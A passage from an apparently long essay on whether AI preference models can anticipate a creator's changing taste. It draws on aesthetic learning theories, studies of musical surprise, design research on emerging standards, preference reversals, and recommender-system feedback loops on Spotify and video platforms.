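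$$A(t) = w_r\, r(t) + w_V\, \Delta V(t)$$

Here $A$ is aesthetic value, and $r$ is the log probability of the image under the person's current expectations, which measures how easily they process it now. $V$ is the average ease with which they can expect to process everything they will see in the long run, and $\Delta V$ is how much this image changes that average. The weights $w_r$ and $w_V$ set how much each term counts. Each image moves the person's expectations a little towards it, so an image that is hard to process now can be valuable because it makes later ones easier to process.

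A small example shows how the terms interact. Let 0 stand for a flat cover and higher numbers for more texture. The illustrator's expectations follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each cover moves the centre a tenth of the way towards it. In the long run, she will see covers that follow a similar curve centred on 2. With $w_r = 1$ and $w_V = 10$, and leaving out constants, the values are:

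| Texture of the cover | Ease now | Change in later ease | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.195 | 1.45 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 0.380 | 1.80 |
| 3 | −4.5 | 0.555 | 1.05 |
| 4 | −8.0 | 0.720 | −0.80 |

Berlyne's inverted U follows from the formula and does not have to be assumed. If she sees covers with a texture of 2 until her expectations are centred on that texture, they become easy to process but she learns nothing from them, and their value falls from 1.80 to 0. With $w_V = 3$, the first such cover is worth −0.86, and repetition raises the value to 0. The same formula can therefore produce boredom in one person and growing fondness in another.

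A later experiment tested a fuller version of the model on 59 people, who rated 55 computer-generated images of dogs. The median correlation between the model's values and a person's ratings was 0.65, compared with 0.01 for predictions from average ratings. The model also explained 17% more of the variance, on average, when it processed the images in the order the person had seen them than in random orders. This is direct evidence that earlier images affect how much people like later ones, although 55 images are a very small part of what anyone has seen.

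### Surprise in melodies and chords

Music suits this kind of research because a computer can estimate how predictable each note is. A statistical model trained on a large body of music gives every possible next note a probability $p$. The surprise of a note is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a note with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise and one with a probability of 1/16 has 4. The listener's uncertainty just before a note is the average surprise of the possible next notes, weighted by their probabilities.

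In 2019, Benjamin Gold and colleagues used a model of this kind to measure surprise and uncertainty in varied real melodies, and compared these measurements with listeners' ratings. They summarise the findings in a later paper, *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*. Liking rose and then fell as complexity increased, and this pattern persisted when listeners heard the melodies repeatedly. Listeners also liked surprising events when they had been fairly sure what was coming, and unsurprising events when they had been unsure. Gold and colleagues interpret this as a reward for learning, because a surprise in a predictable passage shows listeners that they have more to learn, and an expected note in an uncertain passage confirms a tentative guess.

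Cheung and colleagues found the same interaction for chords in *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019). As beim Graben describes the experiment, 39 people used a slider to rate 1,039 chords as they heard them. The chords came from 30 progressions in American chart songs released between 1958 and 1991. The researchers removed the melody and rhythm and put all the progressions in the same key, which took away many other reasons for liking a song.

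The falling side of the curve is not always clear. *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning* reports an inverted U for melodies, but a straight line fitted the ratings about equally well. The melodies may have covered too narrow a range of complexity to show a decline. *Does Amount of Information Support Aesthetic Values?* offers the same explanation for some of the conflicting results in this field. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the inverted U hard to refute, because anyone can say that a study with no downturn didn't include complex enough material.

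According to *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies*, people's ratings of a melody can also shift with context, such as what they have just heard, but the relationship between predictability and liking stays much the same.

Most of these measurements use a large body of music as a substitute for a listener's own past, so the same chord in the same passage gets the same surprise value for everyone. Such values can show that predictability matters on average, but they can't forecast when one person will tire of one song. Schmidhuber's theory implies that people come to prefer more complex music as they learn. An inverted U that persists over several hearings is compatible with that, but its persistence alone doesn't show whether the peak has moved toward more complex music.

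### Recent tests with paintings, faces and hidden graphs

Vessel, Frankel and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a Learning Theory of Aesthetic Appeal*, changed what people knew before asking them what they liked. They trained 24 people to tell Henri Martin's paintings from Alfred Sisley's. On another day, each person rated 80 works by the two artists. After training, people named the right artist for 82% of the paintings they had trained on and 76.5% of new paintings of the same kind. Unfamiliar paintings just beyond the training set also seemed more unusual than ones further away.

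The theory predicts that people will prefer things at the edge of what they know, which are new but still relatable. A painting's appeal had a correlation of 0.33 with how unique it seemed and 0.15 with how familiar it seemed, both in the expected direction. But uniqueness accounted for only about 11% of the variation in appeal, and the same people gave all the ratings being compared. Vessel and colleagues do not report whether the training itself changed which paintings people liked.

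In *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, López and Triesch (2026) tested only the idea that people like what is easy to process. They trained neural networks to compress and reconstruct photographs of faces, without using attractiveness ratings. A face counted as easy to process if a network could reconstruct it accurately from a code close to the expected codes. Across 597 faces that the networks had not trained on, this measure correlated with average attractiveness ratings at about 0.25 to 0.31. Ease of processing may therefore play a part, but it explained less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. The networks had also stopped learning before the test, so the study cannot show how liking changes with exposure.

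For the learning side, the best recent evidence comes from a guessing game. Honda, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Expected Uncertainty Reduction (B-EUR) Model*, define the value of trying a design option as the uncertainty it should remove:

$$\text{value of trying} = \text{uncertainty now} - \text{expected uncertainty afterwards}$$

In one study, 44 people tried to work out the shape of a hidden graph by uncovering ten points, one at a time. On a very jagged graph, one point gives little information about its neighbours, while on a very smooth one, a few points reveal almost everything. People rated graphs between these extremes highest, both for enjoyment and for the value of uncovering a point, and chose them most often. The value of another point also fell as they uncovered more, and fell faster on smoother graphs.

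By the same reasoning, a draft is worth making if the illustrator will learn something from it about other drafts she could make. She might learn very little from an isolated experiment or from the forty-first flat cover. But the game gave people no reason to care whether the graph went up or down, whereas the illustrator cares very much how the cover turns out. The participants were also told to enjoy the game, which may have made them more curious than someone with a deadline.

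### What makers do next

A maker and her audience experience the same work differently. An illustrator may look at a cover for thirty hours while she draws it, and a reader may glance at it for three seconds in a shop. She could tire of a style long before her readers do, and an assistant trained on readers' ratings would keep recommending that style to her.

In *The Clockwork Muse* (1990), the psychologist Colin Martindale argued that audiences' boredom drives much of the history of art. He thought that audiences get used to what artists give them, so artists have to keep increasing novelty to get the same response, and they change styles when the current one has little novelty left to offer. *Does Amount of Information Support Aesthetic Values?* describes a study consistent with this claim, in which American hits became more harmonically surprising over time, particularly those near the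 top of the chart. The study measured surprise against the chords common between 1958 and 1975. However, a change in popular genres could have produced the same trend. Even if Martindale was right, someone in 1975 who knew that harmony would become more surprising would still not have known which chords songwriters would use next.

Individual careers show a pattern as well. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists. A hot streak is a period in which someone produces several high-impact works close together, judged by auction prices, ratings on the film site IMDb or citations. The researchers sorted each person's works into styles or topics and measured their variety with

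$$H = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of works in style $i$ and $n$ is the number of works in the period. Six covers in a single style score 0, six covers in six styles score 1, and four flat covers with two paper ones score 0.36. Jackson Pollock scored 0.59 in the period before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he was making his drip paintings.

In all three professions, people's work tended to be unusually varied before a hot streak and unusually focused once it began. When people shifted from exploring to focusing, the chance that a hot streak was starting was 20.5% higher for artists, 13.8% higher for directors and 19.2% higher for scientists. But the baseline chances that Liu and colleagues report are very low, so the absolute differences are small. The chance rose from 4.0% to about 4.8% for artists and from 7.3% to about 8.7% for scientists. Fewer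 than one in ten such shifts coincided with the start of a hot streak.

The researchers also tried to predict which topic a scientist would focus on during a hot streak. Their model looked at every topic the scientist had already worked on, using features such as how recent, popular and highly cited it was. It correctly classified 89% of topics as chosen or not chosen, compared with 64% for assuming that scientists would stay with the topic of their last paper and 43% for picking one of their topics at random.

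This is good evidence that people's return to earlier ideas is partly predictable. However, the analysis left out the roughly 20% of scientists who focused on a topic they had never studied. It also took as given that a hot streak was about to begin, which only later success could reveal. The topics came from grouping all the papers in a career, including later ones, so making the prediction at the time would have been harder.

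Only about a third of scientists who returned to an earlier topic chose their most recent one, so giving more weight to recent work would often have predicted the wrong topic. If illustrators behave similarly, the best clues to what the illustrator does next may be in her side projects and abandoned drafts, which aren't among her 200 choices. Auction prices and citations also measure other people's responses, and a maker may be pleased with work that never sells.

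### A model that includes the history

A person's taste can change according to a stable rule, which a model can learn if it takes the person's history as an input. In the example with two styles, liking for the familiar one always starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 each time it is shown. A model that assumes a linear change can learn this from two noiseless responses. After the second showing, it could correctly predict that the person will like the new style more from the seventh showing onwards.

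A more general version gives option $x$ a value that depends on the history $h$:

$$r(x \mid h) = b(x) - c \sum_{s \in h} k(x, s)$$

Here $b(x)$ is what the option would be worth to her if she had seen nothing like it, $k(x, s)$ is how similar it is to an item $s$ in her history, from 0 to 1, and $c$ is how much each identical item in her history lowers its value. With $c = 0.1$, five flat covers in her history reduce the value of another flat cover by 0.5 and the value of a cover that is half as similar by 0.25. The model can therefore predict that a cover she has never seen will bore her. Giving older items less weight would let the boredom wear off.

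Real ratings are noisy, so learning $c$ takes more than two showings. If her ratings of one style vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2, five of them give an estimate of $c$ with a standard error of about 0.06. A true decline of 0.1 per showing could then look like almost no decline or a decline of 0.2. Ten ratings reduce the standard error to about 0.02. Data on how quickly other people tire of styles could provide a starting estimate. The estimate can also be negative, which would mean she likes a style more as she gets used to it.

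This answers much of the objection to fixed scores. An assistant could learn how quickly the illustrator tires of a style, whether repetition makes her like it less or more, and which similar styles will start to bore her too. It could then stop offering flat covers at about the right time.

What to offer her next depends on $b(x)$, and her boredom is poor evidence about that. Suppose the paper cover and an embroidered one are both completely unlike anything in her history. Neither then has a repetition penalty, whether she has made four flat covers or forty. Making more flat covers raises the appeal of both equally, relative to another flat cover. She might love one and hate the other, but her record doesn't determine either value, just as it didn't determine the weight on cast shadows.

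The learning theories narrow the choice by favouring options at a moderate distance from what she knows, but there are usually many of these. If covers vary along 20 features, moving one step up or down on any single feature gives 40 different covers, all equally far from her usual work. Brielmann and Dayan's model can choose among them because it gives more value to images that prepare a person for the mix of things they will see in the long run. Its simple version assumes that this mix stays the same.

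That assumption is reasonable for someone who mostly looks at what other people make. But the illustrator partly decides what she will look at next year by deciding what to make. If she takes up cut paper, she will spend months looking at paper and shadows, and studies of them will become worth her time. The model could then explain why she values those studies, but only once it has her decision to take up cut paper, which is what the assistant needed to predict.

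## Standards that form while a work is being made

The illustrator may decide to take up cut paper because of something that happens at her desk, just as she came to want a damaged-looking cover because of an accidental tear. Philosophers, psychologists and design researchers have argued that people who make things often have no complete standard, meaning the criteria by which they judge whether a work succeeds, until the work is under way. If so, her 200 earlier choices can't contain all of the standard she will apply to the poetry cover. But the claim covers several situations, and in some of them her earlier choices are still a good guide.

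### Craft and art

R. G. Collingwood's *The Principles of Art* (1938) uses this idea to separate art from craft. A craftsman knows precisely what he wants to make before he makes it. Someone who plans a table only roughly, as somewhere between two feet by four and three by six, is not a craftsman in Collingwood's sense. An artist starts instead with "a perturbation or excitement" that he cannot identify, and finds out what he feels by expressing it. His effort still has a direction, because he is trying to get one particular thing clear and will reject anything that is merely similar. But he can't work out the steps to a result he doesn't yet know.

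The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* explains that a poet can't plan a poem the way a joiner plans furniture, because a poet with something like a blueprint for a poem would already have composed it. MacIntyre made the same point about predicting the invention of the wheel, but here it is the maker who can't predict the work.

Collingwood's purest examples are small, such as a sculptor who plays with clay and finds it turning into a little dancing man. He admitted that the only works people can make entirely without a plan may be "trifling ones", and that the greatest probably always involve some planning. He also thought that one object could be both art and craft, which matters for a book cover because it has to fit a format and carry a readable title. First Things' *Art, Craft, Expression* raises the related objection that architecture is too functional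 to be art in Collingwood's sense and too artistic to be craft. His distinction probably works better for parts of a job than for whole jobs. Before she starts, the illustrator knows that people must be able to read the title, and a model can learn that from her record, but she may not know yet what the cover should feel like.

Florida International University's lecture notes *R. G. Collingwood* point out that it isn't clear whether Collingwood's artist discovers a feeling or creates one. His description suggests discovery, since the artist has the emotion from the start and only later becomes conscious of what it is. Dilworth (2004), in *Artistic Expression as Interpretation*, argues that Collingwood's view can't account for genuinely creative work, and proposes that artists interpret their initial emotions in creative ways. The difference matters for prediction because an assistant might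 be able to use the music the illustrator plays or the pictures she saves to infer a feeling she already has, but it couldn't infer one she has yet to form.

### What makers learn from their own drafts

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, described designing as a conversation with a situation. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he follows an architecture student who can't get the plan of a school to fit a sloping site. Her teacher lays a simple geometry over the slope and draws what follows from it. This produces some results that neither of them was looking for, and a gallery that began as a minor part of the plan becomes one of its main features. At each step, the designer makes a change, sees how it affects the rest of the design, and decides what to want next partly based on that.

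The programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026) makes a similar claim about whole careers in *But where does taste come from?*, arguing that taste comes from trying things, failing, and having accidents that turn into a style. Her blog post is an opinion and Schön's example is a single lesson, so neither shows how common this is.

In *The Creative Vision* (1976), the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi describe a study in which they gave about thirty male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago a table with 27 objects on it. Each student arranged some of the objects on a second table and drew them. The researchers recorded how many objects he handled, how closely he explored them and how unusual his selection was. They called this behaviour problem finding, because the students had to decide what their drawing would be about before they could work out how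 to draw it. Expert judges rated the drawings of students who did more problem finding as more original. About seven years later, these students also tended to be more successful as artists.

These results suggest that artists do better when they don't settle on an idea too quickly. They are weaker evidence that a standard forms during the work. A student who picks up twenty objects might be searching for one that meets a standard he already has. The sample was also small and came from one school. Success in the art world also depends heavily on other people's judgements.

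Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross came closer to observing a change in the problem itself. In *Creativity in the design process* (2001), they analysed recordings of nine experienced industrial designers who thought aloud for two and a half hours while designing a litter system for Dutch trains. The designers used a partial solution to redefine the problem, then used the new definition to look for more solutions, instead of defining the problem once at the start. For example, several changed what the system had to do after realising that much of the litter was newspapers, which passengers could keep separate from everything else.

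Designers who had this idea tended to treat it as their own discovery, although others in the study had made it too. So an idea can surprise the person who has it and still be fairly predictable to someone who has watched eight other people do the same job.

### Preferences that depend on the question

People can lack a settled preference even about things that already exist. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference when asked a question, rather than recalling one from memory, and that the preference they form depends on the question. Much of the evidence goes back to an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971.

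They showed 173 students six pairs of bets. The two bets in each pair had nearly the same average payoff, as in this example:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose the bet they would rather play in each pair. Later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should ask at least as much for it as for the riskier one. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough, while people choosing between bets focus more on how likely they are to win.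 These bets were hypothetical, but the same pattern appeared when gamblers in a Las Vegas casino played for their own money.

A preference model trained on the students' choices would rank the safer bet higher, and one trained on their prices would rank the riskier bet higher. Each would fit its data. Similarly, the illustrator might pick one of two covers when she compares them but give the other more stars when she rates them separately, and there may be no further fact about which one she really prefers.

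This doesn't make her preferences unpredictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the direction of the reversals before they ran the experiment, and a model that takes the type of question as an input could learn to predict it too. The students' answers changed with the question, but they weren't making anything and didn't have to come up with a new idea of what makes a bet good. The experiment is strong evidence that people don't always have a preference before they are asked, but only indirect evidence that making something gives them new standards.

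### What makers said in recent studies

Several studies published in 2026 asked people who make videos, music and designs about their aims. Many of these people described having an aim they couldn't express, which is different from having no aim yet.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State*, interviewed 12 people who make videos with AI. As the title suggests, they treat a creator's intent as something that changes during the work. But 10 of the 12 creators had trouble putting what they wanted into professional terms, such as shot size and composition. Creators also found it hard to develop an idea without falling into familiar patterns, and some worried that AI suggestions would pull them away from their original direction, which implies that they already had one.

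Jin and colleagues then built VideoMaker, a tool that saves a creator's confirmed decisions as editable notes. Thirty people made one short video with it and another with a plainer AI tool, and had 30 minutes for each. They rated VideoMaker 5.93 out of 7 for exploring ideas, against 4.43 for the other tool, and 22 said it had given them unexpected directions. These answers show that people met options they had not thought of, but they could still have judged those options by the standards they started with. The researchers did not compare people's standards at the start and the end, and half an hour is not long for a new standard to develop.

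In *Decomposing the Associative Chain* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 194 people answered a survey about making music that asked them to describe an idea as they would to an AI system. More than half of the 181 clear descriptions contained a story, such as a whale's fall allowing other life to flourish. At most about a quarter mentioned a musical feature, such as rhythm. Wu and colleagues conclude that people know what to express but not how to express it in music.

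They also interviewed 17 artists who work on commission. Clients often lacked a clear understanding of their own intent, and several artists said that they adjusted the work as that intent became clearer. One artist plays demos to clients, who may then ask for a more intense emotion or a combination of two styles. A client who asks for more intensity may have recognised an old wish or formed a new one, and the artist can't tell which from the request alone.

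The best evidence against the idea that standards change during a project comes from *Towards Decoding Design Intent* (Luz, Grandi and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with ten practitioners about one of their projects. The interviews took place in 2022, before generative AI was common in this kind of work, so they are evidence about making in general. A scriptwriter said that everything around a project's central idea had changed while the idea itself "stayed the same". An architect described design intent as constant throughout a project.

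Another participant's project shows how both descriptions can be true. A video game artist was designing a villain who runs a factory, and set a rule that nobody in this world wears clothes because they are all robots. The artist then realised that armour could imitate clothes, and gave the villain armour that looks like a tuxedo. The broad aim, a powerful and slightly ridiculous boss, stayed the same throughout, but the test for good armour developed during the work. A model that learned the broad aim early on could still have been no help in choosing between two suits of armour.

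These are also memories of finished work, and the participants tended to choose successful projects. Someone looking back at a success may easily describe its aim as clearer and more constant than it was at the time.

### Revealed, refined and constituted targets

Fourati and colleagues provide terms for these differences in their theory of target emergence. A target, in their sense, is whatever determines what counts as success at a particular moment, so it is close to what a standard means here. Their main equation is

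$$G_{t+1} = \Phi_G(\mathcal{H}_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the target at round $t$ of the work. The history $\mathcal{H}_t$ contains everything that has happened so far, including the drafts, the actions of the person and the AI, the person's reactions, and influences that nobody observed. $\Phi_G$ is the process that turns this history into the next target. In ordinary optimisation, the drafts change from round to round but the person judges all of them by the first target, $G_0$. Here each draft can change the target for the next one, a step that Wiggins's account of transformational creativity left to future work.

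The user who asked for a modern coffee shop and then wanted a quiet neighbourhood café changed her target, so even a perfect picture of a modern coffee shop would no longer satisfy her. Fourati and colleagues distinguish this from smaller changes. Asking for a brighter picture would have changed only the picture, while asking for several rough versions from different camera angles before the system refined one would have changed the procedure.

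The equation alone rules nothing out. It also fits a target that never changes, because $\Phi_G$ could simply return the old target every time, and Fourati and colleagues deliberately leave the form of $\Phi_G$ open. The more useful part of the theory is its division of target emergence into three kinds:

- A target is revealed when the person already had it but had not managed to communicate it. For example, a researcher may know what a paper contributes and find the right words only after drafting several versions.
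- A target is refined when it becomes more specific but keeps its direction. A researcher who wants a persuasive paper may work out that this means clarity, solid evidence and accessibility.
- A target is constituted when the interaction forms a standard or replaces one. A designer who began by wanting a minimalist look may end up judging designs by how accessible they are.

The café example could fit any of the three cases. Perhaps the user has always loved quiet cafés, and "modern coffee shop" was the nearest phrase she could think of. Perhaps she vaguely wanted somewhere pleasant to sit, and the pictures helped her decide what that meant. Or perhaps she wanted something sleek until an old armchair in one of the pictures made her care about warmth. She could say "I realised I want a café" in all three cases.

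These differences affect what a preference model can learn from her past choices. If the pictures revealed her target, her past choices may already contain it. If they refined her target, her past choices show the general direction but not the details. If they constituted a new target, her past choices are evidence about a standard she has given up. The illustrator's tear looks like the third case, unless she already liked damaged things. She may, for example, have been collecting torn posters for years.

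Sometimes people seem to have changed their standards when they have only learned more about the options. Fourati and colleagues describe someone who cares equally about quality and cost, finds that the available options cost nearly the same, and then puts more emphasis on quality. Suppose three designs score 3, 6 and 9 for quality and 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9 for cheapness. With equal weights, their totals are 8.0, 11.1 and 13.9. Quality decides the order because cheapness barely varies, so a preference model with fixed weights would rank the designs correctly.

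### Whether the standard was there all along

A sceptic could say that every emerging target is an old preference that the person had never put into words. Fourati and colleagues accept this for revealed targets. Someone can have a stable taste without being able to describe it, as seems to have been true of most of the video creators. This supports the case for preference learning, because people can choose between two pictures without describing either. Spangher and colleagues found that models trained directly on judgements capture a good deal that stated criteria leave out.

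The accident revealed a standard that the illustrator already had if she would have liked a torn cover a week earlier. If she would have thrown it away as spoiled, she was using a different standard then, whatever she was disposed to develop later. The sceptic can still say that she must always have been disposed to like the tear, since she liked it when she saw it. That is true in a sense, but it is true of anything that anyone comes to like, so it can't show that she already had the standard.

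Refinement falls between these cases. An illustrator's wish for a quiet cover doesn't determine whether a pale photograph is better than a small drawing on an empty page. If her answer changes from day to day until she has tried both, she had no definite preference between the two for a model to find before then, even though a loud cover would have been wrong throughout.

### Predicting the whole path

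A more ambitious objection is that a good enough AI could predict how standards will change. It would work out what the illustrator will want after weeks of drafts and give it to her on the first day.

Fourati and colleagues reply that small uncertainties build up over a long interaction. They illustrate this with two possible targets and a 5% chance in every round that the person switches from one to the other, for reasons nobody can observe in advance. The chance of predicting 100 rounds correctly is

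$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

But an assistant doesn't need to predict every round. It only needs to know what she will want at the end. That is hopeless in this example too, because after 100 rounds of random switching the two targets are about equally likely. The reason is that the example lets the target wander back and forth forever. Suppose instead that the café user has a 5% chance in each round of coming to prefer the quiet café, and that she never switches back. The chance that she will have switched within 100 rounds is then

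$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

The assistant still couldn't predict when she would change her mind, but it would be right about the result more than 99% of the time. Its accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether standards drift or settle, and the original calculation assumes that they drift. The train designers who independently thought of separating newspapers suggest that some problems lead different people to the same solution.

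Fourati and colleagues also point out that some targets never settle, so there is no final target to predict. That may be true over an artist's whole career, but an illustrator working on a book cover has to approve a version by the print deadline.

Their most interesting reply is that a person may need to go through the process to approve of its result. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that the user would eventually have chosen the neighbourhood café, and produces a picture of it immediately. She might reject it because she hasn't made the comparisons that would have made it attractive to her. Similarly, if the illustrator hasn't yet struggled with three neat and lifeless drafts, a torn cover could easily just look damaged.

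Fourati and colleagues offer no experiment to show how often this happens. It doesn't always happen, since people sometimes accept at once a design they had never imagined. The illustrator might see the paper cover on a bookshop table and immediately wish she had made it. She would not have needed the drafts, because either her existing standard already covered the design or a new one formed as soon as she saw it.

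They do answer a version of this. If one picture or explanation is enough to change what a person will accept, they count it as part of forming the target, "compressed into a single persuasive exchange". This saves the theory but makes it much weaker. It began as an argument that people would have to keep taking part in creative work however good AI became, but it now requires only that someone look at the result and be persuaded by it. An AI that made every draft itself and showed the illustrator one cover with a sentence of explanation would meet that requirement.

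Wu and colleagues have some evidence that an explanation can partly substitute for the experience of making a work. They played AI-generated music to 60 people who had taken no part in making it, and gave half of them an explanation of how its features related to its theme. One unconventional piece about fire, for example, used a fast tempo for leaping flames and dissonance for danger. The explanations made the music easier to understand, especially the unconventional pieces, though a person can understand a piece without wanting it.

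The reply is more convincing when the illustrator needs what she would have learned by arriving at the design herself. After the torn front cover, she still has to design the spine, the back and perhaps the next book in the series. If she discovered the tear herself, she probably knows whether she likes it for its roughness, the glimpse of the layer underneath or the suggestion of an accident. If she accepted it on sight, she may have to make more drafts to find out. And if one explanation would persuade her to choose the torn cover and another an embroidered one, the assistant is partly deciding what she comes to want, so "prediction" is a doubtful description of what it does.

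### Telling the three kinds apart

Fourati and colleagues suggest looking for three signs of target emergence. People may rewrite their criteria, they may come to prefer options they had ranked lower, and people who start with similar targets may end up with different ones after seeing different suggestions. They warn that none of these signs is enough by itself, because ordinary inconsistency, poor wording or new information about the options could produce similar changes.

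Asking for the same judgements before and after the work would help. Before she starts, the illustrator could write down what she wants and choose between the covers in 40 pairs. Some pairs should differ in ways that might become important later, such as a torn cover against an intact one. When the job is finished, she would judge the same pairs again. With enough makers, researchers could also assign people at random to different series of early drafts. The three kinds of emergence should then leave different patterns:

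| Kind of target | Choices before the work | Choices after the work | Effect of seeing different drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | Already fit the standard she later describes | Much the same | Little effect on the final standard |
| Refined | Steady on the broad aim, erratic on details | Steady on both | Some effect on details |
| Constituted | Fit a different standard, or none | Fit the new standard, often reversing earlier choices | Can lead to different standards |

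If she normally makes the same choice 85% of the time when she sees a pair again, about 6 of her 40 choices should change through inconsistency alone. If 18 change, and 16 of those move towards damaged covers, inconsistency is no longer a believable explanation, but boredom with neat covers could still be. A third round of choices a few months later, after she has worked on other things, would help rule out boredom, because boredom should fade and a new standard is more likely to last.

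The same study could test whether makers' approval depends on having worked through drafts. Some makers, again selected at random, would skip the drafts and see a finished cover that a model predicts they would eventually want. The others would see such a cover only after working through their own drafts. If both groups approved equally often, working through drafts would not be necessary for approval, at least for that kind of job. If the makers who had worked through drafts approved much more often, Fourati and colleagues would have the evidence their reply now lacks.

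The early comparisons could change what the makers want. If people construct preferences in response to questions, an illustrator asked to choose between a torn cover and an intact one may start thinking about tearing before she has cut any paper. Half of the makers should therefore begin work without seeing the pairs. If they end up wanting different things from the makers who saw the pairs, the comparisons have helped to form the standard they were meant to measure.

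## What acting on a learned taste does to the taste and to novelty

An assistant that uses a preference model helps create the data the model later learns from. The illustrator can only choose among the covers the assistant shows her, and those resemble her earlier choices. The model may then learn a narrower taste than she really has. Her taste may also change, because she gets used to what she sees.

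### How a slight lean grows

In each round of the loop, the assistant predicts how much the illustrator will like each cover, shows her the ones it rated highest, records her responses and retrains on them.

Suppose she likes flat and textured covers equally and approves half of those she sees in each style. By chance, the record starts with 11 approvals of flat covers and 9 of textured ones. In each round, the assistant shows her 200 covers, divided between the styles in proportion to the square of each style's latest number of approvals. Squaring represents any ranking system that gives the leading option more than its share of approvals would justify. In the first round, 11² is 121 and 9² is 81, so about 60% of the covers are flat.

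| Round | Flat covers shown | Textured covers shown | Flat covers approved | Textured covers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 138 | 62 | 69 | 31 |
| 3 | 166 | 34 | 83 | 17 |
| 4 | 192 | 8 | 96 | 4 |
| 5 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Her taste never changed. The assistant mistakenly counted approvals without dividing by the number of covers of each style she had seen. Dividing would have given a 50% approval rate for both styles, and the assistant would have shown them equally. But this correction works only if she keeps seeing both styles. If she came to love textured covers after round 5, the record would contain no sign of it.

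Real recommender systems have the same problem. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that users respond only to what a system shows them, and that training on those responses strengthens the profile the system already had. Some methods designed to broaden people's interests have this problem too. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that certain exploration models learn from how people have already moved between interests on the platform.

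In practice, she might also get bored with flat covers and approve fewer of them, which would slow the drift, or grow fonder of them and speed it up. So arithmetic alone can't show how far real systems narrow people's choices.

### Listening on Spotify

A system can affect how varied each person's choices are and how much people differ from one another, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose four illustrators each work in a different style. If an assistant persuades all four to use the same two styles, each illustrator's work becomes more varied, but the group's work becomes more alike.

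Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied variety within a person's listening. They used data from more than 100 million users in July 2019. Each song had a position in a 40-dimensional space, based on which songs people put in the same playlists. A listener's score was

$$GS = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j \cos(s_j, \mu)$$

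where $s_j$ is the position of song $j$, $w_j$ is how often the person played it, and $\mu$ is the average position of everything they played. Someone who plays one song over and over scores 1. Someone who divides their time equally between two songs at right angles in this space scores about 0.71. A lower score means more varied listening.

For the vast majority of Spotify users, the music they found themselves was more varied than the music an algorithm picked. Over a year, people whose listening became more varied also tended to move away from algorithmic playlists and radio. Among people with similar levels of activity, varied listeners were up to 25 percentage points more likely to stay with Spotify and up to 35 percentage points more likely to pay for it.

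These are all correlations, and they could arise without the algorithm narrowing anyone's taste if people use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want something different. Anderson and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on 540,000 users, but it compared ways of ordering songs in playlists and did not test whether recommendations narrow taste. Ordering songs by similarity to the listener's taste, rather than by popularity, increased listening by 26% among people with narrow tastes and 10% among people with broad ones.

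Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, came closer to a test. They randomly assigned 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there to see one of two shelves of ten podcasts. One shelf held podcasts chosen to suit the person's music listening, and the other held podcasts popular with people of the same age group, gender and country. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%. It also increased variety across users by 5.96%, meaning that the podcasts they streamed were less alike from one user to another.

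Among people who streamed at least one podcast, individual variety was 11.51% lower with personalisation. Holtz and colleagues warn that this difference isn't causal, although it resembles the narrowing that critics of recommender systems expect. People were assigned at random, but personalisation led more people to try a podcast, so the comparison among listeners wasn't random. The additional listeners may have sampled fewer categories than the people who would have listened anyway.

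Other evidence is mixed, so we can't assume that personalisation always narrows taste. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who adopted Spotify became less alike in their listening, after adjusting for the increase in how much music they played. *Follow the guides* (2021) suggests that algorithmic and editorial recommendations may have opposite effects on variety, depending on the kind of user.

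### Offering unfamiliar things

Platforms can also show people things for which the model's predictions are less certain, which researchers call exploration. Su and colleagues tested it on a short-video platform with billions of users. An ordinary experiment would have missed much of the effect, because a video that became popular in the exploration group would reach the comparison group too. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users, giving each group its own catalogue.

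One group had slots reserved for new and little-seen videos. Over three months, about 48% more videos in that group went on to collect at least 10,000 positive responses, and the increase was similar at much higher thresholds. In a separate four-week experiment, the researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. Fewer of those users had satisfying visits each day, and the loss grew over time. The experiments make a good case that exploration helps users by keeping the catalogue rich, but they mainly concern how videos find an audience rather than how a person finds a new taste.

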